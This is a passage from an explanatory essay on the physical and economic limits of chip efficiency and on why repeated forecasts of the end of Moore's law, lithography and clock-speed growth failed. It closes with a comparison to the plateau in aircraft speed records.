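The 40 per cent rate may not last. In an account from the National Academies, NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, attributes the past decade's gains in AI-chip efficiency to shorter number formats rather than smaller transistors. Formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, so there are few bits left to remove. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 from four years earlier, a gain of about 12 per cent a year. At that slower rate, chips would take more than forty years to use up the 16-bit headroom.

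Most later work reuses the 2023 estimate. Davidson and colleagues use it, as does *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It puts the floor at about 100 fJ per operation and warns that chips are already close to it, but Rubin's 4-bit operations use half that. The floor may still hold for longer numbers, but it is hard to interpret without a specified number format.

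Frank and Edwards make a stronger case that the limit is near. They find that the chip industry's own roadmap, which runs to 2037, has only a twofold improvement left in the energy efficiency of basic logic, with perhaps another fourfold possible before thermal noise causes trouble. On that roadmap, the energy of a single logic signal levels off at around 0.2 fJ. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a complete 4-bit operation, which involves hundreds of transistors, could use the same amount. The estimates differ so much because Ho and colleagues consider an ideal CMOS chip, while the roadmap includes the wiring and oversized parts that practical circuits need. Their 200-fold headroom is best read as what the technology might allow, which is more than manufacturers plan to deliver.

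### The brain as evidence

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at that power, whatever the limits of silicon are. A single Rubin GPU uses 90 times as much.

It is less clear that the brain is more efficient per operation. Frank and Edwards roughly estimate that the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, fire a total of 700 trillion times a second. That comes to about 29 fJ per firing, a little over half the energy of Rubin's 4-bit operation. *More than MACs* (2025) gives a range of 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule for the brain. Most of the 170 AI chips in its survey fall below that range, but Rubin's peak of 19 trillion is within it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain could be up to a hundred times as efficient as the best chips. It still puts the brain's efficiency at about a millionth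 of what Landauer's limit allows.

All these comparisons treat one synapse firing as one arithmetic operation, but it may be equivalent to more or less than that. The brain is also built very differently from a chip. Its neurons fire about once a second on average, whereas an H100 runs at 1.8 billion cycles a second. Its memory is in the synapses that do the computing, so it avoids most of the traffic between processor and memory, and its circuits fill three dimensions. Markov thinks biological systems have an advantage because their algorithms and spatial layout developed together. So the brain does not show that a digital silicon chip could be as energy-efficient.

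Brains and computers may differ more in how much each operation achieves than in how much energy it uses. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations. The 100-megawatt data centre described by NVIDIA could perform that many in about 12 minutes at peak speed, using 20 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years, so if the estimate is roughly right, the data centre needs only about four times as much energy for the same number of operations. Yet *GATE* puts the training of Google's Gemini Ultra (2023) at 5×10²⁵ operations, fifty times the human figure, though the model fell well short of human ability in many respects. Better algorithms could close much of this gap without more efficient chips.

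### Limits within the next ten years

At 40 per cent a year, efficiency would rise about 29-fold in a decade. Landauer's limit would not prevent that, since closing the 3.6-million-fold gap at that rate would take 45 years. Lloyd's and Bekenstein's limits are more than a century away even at the pace of Moore's law. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for CMOS also leaves room for a 29-fold gain, although the low end of their range leaves room for only a little more than that.

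The roadmap for transistors is a more immediate problem. Frank and Edwards compared world-leading supercomputers from 1997 and 2022. Efficiency had risen about 41,600-fold, with a factor of 200 coming from better devices and 208 from better design of the whole system. If the two go on contributing equally, a 29-fold gain needs a factor of about 5.4 from each. Thermal noise leaves room for an eightfold gain from devices, but the roadmap includes only a twofold gain. Unless better system design makes up the difference, efficiency will improve more slowly than it has.

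Energy supply may become the limit even sooner. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, so a 40 per cent gain in efficiency offsets only a small part of the growth. The power needed to train them has doubled each year. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year-long training run on ideal CMOS chips, using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations. That is roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size around 2037, several years before chips became that efficient.

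## Why forecasts of the end of Moore's law kept failing

The ultimate limits on computing are remote, so people who predict the end of Moore's law usually point to something nearer, such as the wavelength of light or the thickness of an insulating layer. Many of them were engineers at leading chip companies, and the dates they predicted kept passing. The best-documented case is lithography, the process that prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examined why, since 1977, experts had been predicting the end of printing with light. Henderson had interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and gathered the costs of every project to develop a printing machine between 1962 and 1986.

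### How light prints a chip

A chipmaker coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. A machine shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit, and focuses the image onto the wafer. The chipmaker then washes away the exposed resist and uses the remaining pattern to guide the next step, such as adding a layer of metal. In the early 1990s a chip could need twenty rounds of this process.

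Because light is a wave, no lens can focus it to a perfect point. The smallest feature a machine can print is

R = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the quality of the resist and how tightly the factory controls the process. Engineers can print finer features with a shorter wavelength, a larger aperture or a lower k₁.

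A larger aperture has a drawback. The depth of focus, D, is the range of heights within which the wafer's surface stays sharp:

D = 0.5 · λ / NA²

Doubling the aperture halves the size of the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, so the factory has to keep its wafers flatter and position them more precisely.

### The limit of 1.44 micrometres

In the late 1970s, the machines used light of 436 nanometres (nm) and had an aperture of about 0.167. Engineers took k₁ to be about 1, so the smallest feature was 2.6 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). Experts doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nm would be practical, which gave them a limit for the whole technology:

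R = 1 × 240 nm / 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nm = 1.44 µm

Henderson calls the 240 nm light the "i-line", but that name normally refers to 365 nm light, for which the formula gives a coarser limit of 2.2 µm. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, so experts expected one of them to replace light before 1990.

The weak point in this calculation was the aperture. Manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

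D / R = 0.5 / (k₁ · NA)

If k₁ is 1, this ratio is 3 at an aperture of 0.167. The supposed limit on lenses therefore depended on how much focusing error chip factories could tolerate. It also depended on the design of the leading machines, which focused light with mirrors and were very hard to build with a larger aperture.

Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978 and did not have this restriction. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and made much better lenses, although experts had thought lens-making was a mature craft with little left to gain. Chip factories also learned to work with a depth of focus only about equal to the smallest feature. That permits an aperture of 0.5, which lowers the limit at a wavelength of 240 nm to 0.48 µm. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research laboratories. With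 k₁ at 0.5, the limit is 0.24 µm, a sixth of the original figure at the same wavelength.

Henderson concludes that experts had mistaken "levels of current performance" for absolute limits. Years of small improvements to one design had made the assumptions behind it so familiar that nobody examined them. The mistake was expensive, since IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were designed for features of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 they had to reach 0.1 µm to be worth buying. By then experts had a new limit for light, about 0.20 µm, and expected to need a replacement within three or four years, but this forecast was also wrong.

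Henderson goes further and argues that predictions based on a technology's internal logic are likely to be fundamentally misleading. That seems too strong, because the formula was right and only the numbers put into it were wrong. Diffraction theory sets a minimum of 0.25 for k₁ when evenly spaced lines are printed in one exposure, and the numerical aperture of a lens in air cannot exceed 1. With those values, an engineer in 1977 would have calculated a limit of 60 nm at a wavelength of 240 nm, which is 24 times finer than the limit the experts announced.

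### From 193 nanometres to extreme ultraviolet

Even the ceiling of 1 on the aperture holds only when there is air between the lens and the wafer. Water bends light more than air does, so filling the gap with water raises the ceiling to about 1.44 for 193 nm light. Machines that use this method, called immersion lithography, reach an aperture of 1.35. The next generation uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, first with an aperture of 0.33 and then, in "high-NA" machines, 0.55.

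| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest feature, k₁ = 1 | Smallest feature, k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-1970s forecast | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1,440 nm | 360 nm |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 25 nm | 6 nm |

Immersion machines came close to the floor. According to a post on the chip industry site SemiWiki, they could print a pattern that repeats every 80 nm in a single exposure. Each line is then about 40 nm wide, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.28. Chipmakers then began printing the lines in two interleaved passes, a method called double patterning, which reduced the repeat distance to about 50 nm. This worked because the floor applies to each exposure separately, but the second pass doubled the time needed.

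In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, Levinson (2002), of the chip maker AMD, warned that the industry was clearly approaching the physical limits of printing with light. He expected that the "45 nm" generation of chips would need something new, such as EUV, unless an invention significantly changed the existing method. Chipmakers produced that generation and several later ones with 193 nm light, helped by immersion and double patterning, which were inventions of the kind Levinson had allowed for.

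Forecasts of when new lithography methods would arrive were too optimistic. The lithographer Chris Mack wrote in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that EUV was supposed to arrive as early as 2004. A SemiWiki blogger recalled a 2003 forecast that the industry would adopt 157 nm light in 2007 and EUV in 2009. Chipmakers never adopted 157 nm light, and EUV entered volume production only in 2019. The blogger was too pessimistic about EUV, writing "It's not happening".

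The delay had good technical reasons. Almost every material, including glass and air, absorbs EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only 60 to 70 per cent of the light, as Moore noted in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), so less than 3 per cent remains after ten mirrors. The tolerance for focusing errors is also much smaller. The simple formula gives a high-NA machine a depth of focus of about 22 nm, compared with 4,300 nm in the late-1970s forecast.

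### Real obstacles and misread ones

Lithography was only one of the supposed barriers. The table lists other dated forecasts from people inside the industry. Gordon Moore's earlier forecasts come from *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). The later ones come from two news reports, *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* (2005) and TechCentral.ie's *Moore gives his law 10-15 years* (2007).

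| Year | Forecaster | Forecast and reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Moore | Doubling would slow from every year to every two years by about 1980, because designers had little wasted space left to remove | The new pace was right, but it began at once |
| 1995 | Moore | Conventional optics would not work below 0.18 µm, and rising costs would slow progress | 193 nm light printed features of 0.04 µm |
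| 1998–99 | Paul Packan and colleagues at Intel | Conventional transistors would reach their limit in 2002, because of leaking current | Chipmakers accepted more leakage, then changed the material |
| 2005 | Moore | A fundamental limit was 10 to 20 years away, because transistors were approaching the size of atoms | Density was still rising in 2026, but slowly |
| 2007 | Moore | A fundamental limit was 10 to 15 years away | Density was still rising in 2026, but slowly |

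The obstacle in Packan's forecast was real. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, controls the current in the silicon below. A thin insulating layer of silicon dioxide separates the gate from the silicon, and engineers had to make this layer thinner as they made transistors shorter. When the layer is only a few atoms thick, electrons can leak through it by quantum tunnelling. In *MOS Scaling* (1998), Thompson, Packan and Bohr set the limit at about 1.6 nm for a transistor with a gate 0.1 µm long, because they calculated that at this thickness the tunnelling leakage would equal the current already leaking through the transistor when it was switched off.

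They also identified a possible way round it. Some materials hold more charge than silicon dioxide at the same voltage and thickness, so a thicker layer of one of them could give the gate the same control with less leakage. But *The End of the Roadmap for Silicon Dioxide* (1999), from Bell Labs, observed that nobody had yet identified a suitable replacement. When Packan repeated the warning in the journal *Science*, the press dropped the qualification. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) announced that Moore's law was "about to be repealed", although it also noted that earlier predictions of a standstill had proved false.

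Chipmakers first went past the limit by tolerating more leakage. Moore's 2006 chapter shows a production transistor with a silicon dioxide layer 1.2 nm thick. It also shows an experimental replacement for that layer that was 3.0 nm thick, held 1.6 times as much charge at the same voltage and leaked less than a hundredth as much. At equal thickness, the new material would therefore hold four times as much charge. Intel adopted a hafnium-based insulator for its 45 nm chips in 2007. Packan and colleagues were right that silicon dioxide was near its limit, but Moore's law could continue with a different material.

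Moore gave a similar warning about optics in 1995. He said correctly that almost everything absorbs the shorter wavelengths that finer features seemed to require. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time the materials problem was fundamental. Immersion lithography let the industry print much finer features without using those wavelengths, and EUV machines later replaced the lenses with mirrors.

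Other forecasts misread the physics or the statistics. In the early 1960s only 10 to 20 per cent of transistors worked. Critics reasoned that an eight-transistor chip would work with a probability of 0.2⁸, or about one in 400,000, so nobody could ever make such chips economically. They assumed that each transistor fails independently, but many defects are spots on the wafer, and one spot can ruin several neighbouring transistors. As Mack explains, an eight-transistor chip turned out to be about as likely to work as a single transistor.

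Moore made a mistake of this sort himself. Around 1959 he concluded that no chips would work on wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch (19 mm), because the quality of the silicon fell so quickly with size. He was extrapolating from measurements of the crystals of the day, and by 2005 manufacturers were using 300 mm wafers. Extrapolation could also be too optimistic. Moore's 1975 paper suggested that wafers would keep growing at the same rate, which implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) recalls an Intel forecast from 2002 that processors would run at 30 gigahertz by 2010, about eight times the speed they reached.

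Forecasters also kept placing the end about the same number of years away. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Mark Bohr, one of Packan's co-authors, as saying "The end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away". *FAB Expectations*, from the optics society SPIE, reports a similar joke among lithographers that the death of printing with light is always seven years away.

The way the industry plans its research helps explain why these forecasts kept failing. Moore said in 2007 that for as long as he could remember, the fundamental limits had been two or three generations ahead. Engineers mostly work on the next few generations, so problems beyond those usually have no solution yet. The industry's official roadmap marked these unsolved problems in red, and SpaceNews reports that engineers called the red parts the "red brick wall". Problems several years away are normally unsolved, so a red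 mark was little evidence of whether anyone would solve them.

### What kept the trend going

For decades, halving a transistor's area roughly halved its cost, because the cost of finished silicon per unit area stayed nearly constant, at about a billion dollars an acre by Moore's estimate. Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cut its power use, a rule called Dennard scaling.

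Keeping the cost of silicon constant took continual work. Mack gives three reasons it stayed constant: the share of working chips rose from around 20 per cent in the 1970s to between 80 and 90 per cent, wafers grew larger, and lithography machines became 100 times as fast over 35 years while their price rose by the same factor.

Competition then made the trend partly self-fulfilling. Around 1980 American companies tried ambitious new designs for 64-kilobit memory chips, and most of them ran late. In earlier years, these delays would have held up the whole generation of chips. But Japanese companies had upgraded their previous design, and they reached the market almost two years ahead and took most of it. After that, no company could risk falling behind the expected pace. Moore wrote that once everyone recognised that a new generation came every three years, companies moved to every two years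 to get ahead of their rivals.

A shared target can focus investment but doesn't guarantee a solution. EUV lithography was on the industry's roadmap but arrived about fifteen years after the first target date.

The industry also had to put far more research into each doubling. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average pay of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. They define research productivity as

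research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth rate of transistors per chip as constant at 35 per cent a year, which is equivalent to doubling every two years. Because the number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

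The exact figure depends on which spending counts. In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell only 8-fold under the narrowest definition for the whole industry. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352-fold, but Intel was three years old in 1971, so that figure largely reflects the company's own growth. The estimates also treat every doubling as the same amount of progress, although a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971. Even so, research effort rose steeply while the growth rate described by Moore's law stayed steady. If productivity kept falling at the same rate and the number of researchers stopped growing, that growth rate would halve in about ten years, even without a physical barrier.

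Moore saw a related financial limit in 1995. Chip sales had been about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986. On the existing trend, they would reach 1 per cent by about 2005 and 10 per cent by about 2025. Moore doubted that they could go much above 1 per cent and concluded that money would increasingly control the pace of progress. Sales growth did slow, sooner than he expected. SPIE put annual sales at about $250 billion in 2008, which was roughly 0.4 per cent of world output. Moore's law still continued for years afterwards.

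### A law that changed its meaning

Moore's law also survived because people changed what it meant. If the yearly doubling in Moore's 1965 forecast had continued until 1985, leading chips would have had about 67 million components, but they had around two million. Someone who predicted in 1974 that yearly doubling was about to end would have been right, but hardly anyone remembers the slowdown as the end of Moore's law, because people kept using the name for the slower pace.

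Later versions of the law measured different things. In the 1980s people mostly applied it to memory chips, where the doubling time was about 26 months. Others applied it to transistor counts in processors, or to computing speed, where the popular figure was 18 months. Mack distinguished an early period, when companies put more components on each chip, from a later one, when they made each transistor smaller and cheaper. He expected a third in which companies would combine different kinds of device on one chip.

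The early data were also less regular than they looked. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. He later explained that hardly any chips from those years came close to the complexity manufacturers could have achieved. Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, reprinted the graph in 1977 without that context, which made the growth look uninterrupted.

These changes make the record less impressive, but they do not fully account for it. Moore stated the two-year pace in advance, and the number of transistors on leading chips roughly followed it for about four decades. Redefinition mainly affects how forecasts are scored. A prediction that "Moore's law will end" can be true of doubling every year, false of doubling every two years and undecided for cost per transistor.

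The failed forecasts are also a selected sample. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and Henderson chose printing with light because of its "unexpectedly long old age". Failed predictions about such technologies are weak evidence of how often predictions of a limit fail in general. Many other technologies in the same industry did not last or never arrived. Moore's 1975 timing was wrong because he expected charge-coupled devices, a type of memory, to sustain yearly doubling for a few more years. Stray radiation from the chips' packaging corrupted the stored data, and Intel dropped the product. X-ray lithography and 157 nm light also failed, and few people outside the industry have heard of them.

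Selection also affects which forecasters are remembered. At a conference in 1964, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer, which Moore thought was ridiculous. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million gates a year, which Moore thought was perceptive. Knowles was right, and Haggerty's figure was far too low. Moore later called his own extrapolation a "lucky guess".

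### How much scaling had slowed by 2026

For more than fifty years, the smallest features on chips shrank by about 12 per cent a year, according to SPIE's *What Could Kill*, an account of a 2019 panel on the future of Moore's law. At that rate, the number of features that fit in a given area doubles every 2.7 years. The panel's moderator said progress had recently slowed.

Growth in transistor density has slowed much more since. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "5 nm" generation in 2020 and its "2 nm" generation in late 2025. By its own figures, density for a typical mix of circuits rose by about 30 per cent from 5 nm to 3 nm and by at least 15 per cent from 3 nm to 2 nm. Density therefore grew by a factor of about 1.5 in five years, whereas doubling every two years would have given a factor of 5.7. Memory cells lowered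 the average because they hardly shrank between 5 nm and 3 nm.

The names of these generations hide the slowdown because they no longer describe any real dimension. On a 5 nm chip, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nm apart, or more than 200 silicon atoms, according to The Chip Letter. So the size of atoms, the barrier Moore named in 2005, has not caused the slowdown so far.

AI chips have done better, partly because designers now join several pieces of silicon together. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece, and its Rubin GPU, from 2026, has 336 billion on two. The total rose 4.2-fold in four years, slightly faster than Moore's two-year doubling. But the number on each piece rose only 2.1-fold, a doubling about every 3.7 years. So whether Moore's law still holds for these chips depends on whether two joined pieces count as one chip.

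Cost per transistor is harder to track, because chipmakers do not publish it. Mack estimated in 2015 that the cost per square centimetre had risen by about 10 per cent a year over the previous decade, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by 25 per cent a year. The cost of a transistor was therefore still falling by about 17 per cent a year, but Mack thought it might begin to rise in 2015. TSMC's transistor density has more recently grown by only about 8 per cent a year, so if the cost per square centimetre has kept rising by 10 per cent, transistors are no longer getting cheaper. Industry leaders disagreed about what to call this. In September 2022 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead, while Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, said that it was "alive and well".

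Machine prices are part of the problem. A lithography machine cost about $12,000 when Moore co-founded Intel in 1968. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, shipped its first high-NA model to Intel in late 2023 for a reported $275 million. The price rose about 23,000-fold, which is a doubling every 3.8 years.

Moving to a wavelength shorter than EUV would probably cost even more. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–SPIE ALP- Are there no more wavelengths?*, reports that lithographers at their annual conference were asking whether EUV would be the last wavelength, since anything shorter faces economic and technical barriers. Speakers still presented a roadmap to 2040, and one company proposed printing with helium atoms instead of light. Hutcheson, an industry analyst, had been sceptical about shorter wavelengths before the conference but wrote afterwards that he was no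 longer so sure.

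## Trends that did stop, in chips and in aircraft

Transistors kept shrinking past one predicted end after another, but clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, almost stopped rising. Intel's 8088 processor of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz (million steps a second), and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, billion steps a second). Clock speed had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years, as Gruener notes in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, doubling every 2.6 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast.

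The economist Neil Thompson (2020) extended the older trend in clock speed, which rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002, and calculated that it would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018. The real chip in his comparison had six cores (separate processors on one piece of silicon), each running at 4 GHz. Even a program that used all six perfectly would have had less than a tenth of the extrapolated speed.

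### Why clock speed rose and why it stopped

The power a chip needs to keep charging and discharging its switches and wires is

P = C · V² · f

C is the circuit's capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and cut the voltage by the same factor. If that factor is 0.7, each transistor takes up half the area, has 0.7 times the capacitance, and can switch about 1.4 times as fast because everything is closer together. The table compares this with a chip whose voltage stays fixed.

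| After one generation, relative to before | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area after five generations | 1 | 32 |

The left column shows Dennard scaling, in which each generation gave designers twice as many transistors, all of them faster, with no extra heat. In the right column, the heat doubles with each generation. Five such generations would take NVIDIA's H100 from 86 watts per square centimetre to about 2,750, nearly half of what the Sun's surface emits over the same area.

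Supply voltage stopped falling at about 1 volt because of leakage current. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still flows because a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across. Lowering the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts makes this leakage about ten times larger, so lowering it by 300 millivolts makes the leakage at least a thousand times larger. This effect depends on temperature and hardly on size, so shrinking the transistor does not help. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold, or the transistor switches slowly.

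The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) names two limits that ended Dennard scaling, the thickness of the gate's insulating layer and the leakage of electrons through the switch itself. Chipmakers solved the first with a new insulating material, but nobody has found a comparable fix for the second. The leakage limit is a trade-off between energy and speed, not an absolute barrier. Markov puts the lowest workable supply voltage at around 0.2 volts and notes that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy, but they are slow.

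If voltage stays fixed, power per unit of area rises 1.4-fold with each chip generation, even if clock speed is fixed too. After five generations, only about 18 per cent of the chip could run at once within the old heat limit. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

The industry anticipated these problems. According to the forum post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Dennard's 1974 paper warned that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired", and a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi concluded that leakage would remain fairly unproblematic until 2004. Clock speeds stalled that year, but the 1995 paper's guidelines only ran to 2004, so it is hard to say how much foresight this took. Engineers did not know whether somebody would find a way round the problem, as somebody usually had.

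### The 10 GHz chip that never came

The industry's roadmaps initially projected that processors would run at 10 GHz in the 45 nm generation, which arrived in 2007, but actual processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Markov blames the habit of assuming solutions long before anyone had developed them. Until 2000, the roadmap projected that clock speed would double every generation. Faster transistors supplied a factor of 1.4, and designers got the rest by splitting the work into shorter steps. Shorter steps also produced more heat, and each step still had to last long enough for a signal to pass through several transistors. The 2007 edition cut the projected gain to at most 1.25-fold per generation, because a chip could affordably give off only about 120 watts.

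The roadmap's numbers were partly targets, with no promise that they would be met, but other people used them as forecasts. According to its source note, Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* uses historical data up to 1999 and values from the 2002 roadmap for 2001 to 2016, so the later part of its exponential curve came from the industry's plans.

Intel changed course within a few months. In May 2004 it cancelled two single-core designs and reassigned their engineers (Singer, 2004, *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*). In July it postponed a 4 GHz Pentium 4, and on 14 October it cancelled the chip. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel gave no specific reason, though an analyst suspected power and heat were the cause. On the same day, The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006. Intel first sold a processor with a standard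 speed of 4 GHz in 2014.

A 4 GHz chip was physically possible in 2004. CDRinfo quoted an analyst who thought Intel could probably make one, and hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz. But a higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, so power grows roughly with the cube of the speed. Going from 3.8 to 6 GHz takes nearly four times the power, and the Pentium 4 already used about 115 watts. That much power requires elaborate cooling, which a hobbyist might put up with but an office buying a thousand computers would not.

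### Many slower processors

The power formula also implied a way forward, which was to replace one core with two that each run at half the clock speed. Together they take as many steps per second as the single core did, and slower circuits need less voltage. If the voltage falls to 0.7 of its old value, the two cores use half the power of the original.

This only works if the two cores can share the job. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among n cores and the rest must run in sequence, the task finishes faster by a factor of

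1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be divided among cores limits how much extra cores can speed it up. When 90 per cent of a task can be divided, six cores make it four times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. When 99.9 per cent can be divided, a thousand cores make it 500 times as fast. Drawing an image divides this well because a computer can work out most pixels separately. Graphics processors are built for such tasks, and they also suit physical simulations and neural networks. The H100, a graphics processor, runs at less than half the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium 4 but has about 17,000 small arithmetic units. A program in which each step needs the previous step's result gains almost nothing from those extra units.

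Adding cores to ordinary processors did not restore the old growth in performance. Thompson shows performance improving by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003, then by 23, 12 and finally 4 per cent a year in successive periods up to 2018. The slowdown did make specialised chips more attractive. When general processors were improving by 48 per cent a year, the designer of a specialised chip 100 times as fast at one job would have needed to make about 83,000 copies to justify the cost, because customers could wait for a better general chip. At 8 per cent a year, 15,000 copies are enough. A replacement can therefore become worthwhile *because* the old trend has stalled, which favours those who expect replacements to turn up.

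### The airspeed record

Aircraft speeds rose through a succession of engine types. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 had a ground speed of about 11 km/h. By 1939 a propeller plane had reached 755 km/h. But propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and fifty years later the fastest piston-engined racer reached only 850 km/h. Jets first flew in 1939 and raised the record to 975 km/h in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record grew by an average of 26 km/h a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, raised it in one flight by as much as the earlier trend would have in 19 years. The record then grew by an average of 208 km/h a year until 1965.

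On 28 July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane flew at 3,529.56 km/h, only 6 per cent faster than its forerunner had flown in 1965. No crewed jet has officially beaten that speed. The FAI, the international body that certifies such records, now lists it as "retired by changes of the sporting code" in *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*. SR-71s flew faster outside record attempts, according to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*.

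People who use aircraft as an analogy often get the details wrong. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* quotes Carl Anderson of IBM, who argued in 2009 that Moore's law was ending and cited aircraft, whose performance he said grew exponentially "until they reached the speed of sound". That is about right for airliners, but the aircraft speed record rose fastest after jets had passed the speed of sound.

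*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the plateau differently, saying that ramjets reached a fundamental limit at about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet has no compressor and uses its own forward motion to compress the incoming air. The SR-71's engines were officially turbojets, though at top speed they worked partly like ramjets. However, ramjets can work up to about 5,300 km/h, and other aircraft have flown faster still. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 11,000 km/h with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air still moving faster than sound. Neither appears on the usual graph, so the plateau is partly a result of how the record is defined. AI Impacts and similar lists count only crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, and a bomber carried both of these into the air.

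### Physics, cost and demand

The main physical obstacle above the speed of sound is heat. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop against its nose reaches a temperature of about

T₀ = T · (1 + M²/5)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude the air is at about −56 °C. An airliner at Mach 0.85 heats it to −25 °C, the supersonic airliner Concorde at Mach 2 to about 120 °C, and the SR-71 at Mach 3.3 to about 420 °C. Aluminium is too weak at that temperature, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. The X-15's fastest flight damaged the aircraft so badly that it never flew again.

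Each increase in speed also saves less time. A 6,000 km flight takes 6 hours 40 minutes at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3 hours 20 minutes, and doubling it again saves only half as much. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and from 1973 the United States did not allow it to fly supersonically over land. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The military also had less use for speed, because satellites could photograph a country without anyone flying over it.

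IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* calculates that the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6 per cent a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and has barely changed since. If that trend had continued, airliners would now fly at about 36,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. According to *Slowdown* (Ammous, 2017), commercial flights take longer than they used to.

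It seems fair to say that physics decided how steeply the cost rose, and demand decided where on that slope people stopped.

### Curves that ran to infinite speed

In the mid-twentieth century, extrapolating travel speed seemed to work very well. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described its success in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles through history and extended the curve. The extended curve reached orbital speed in late 1957 and the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959.

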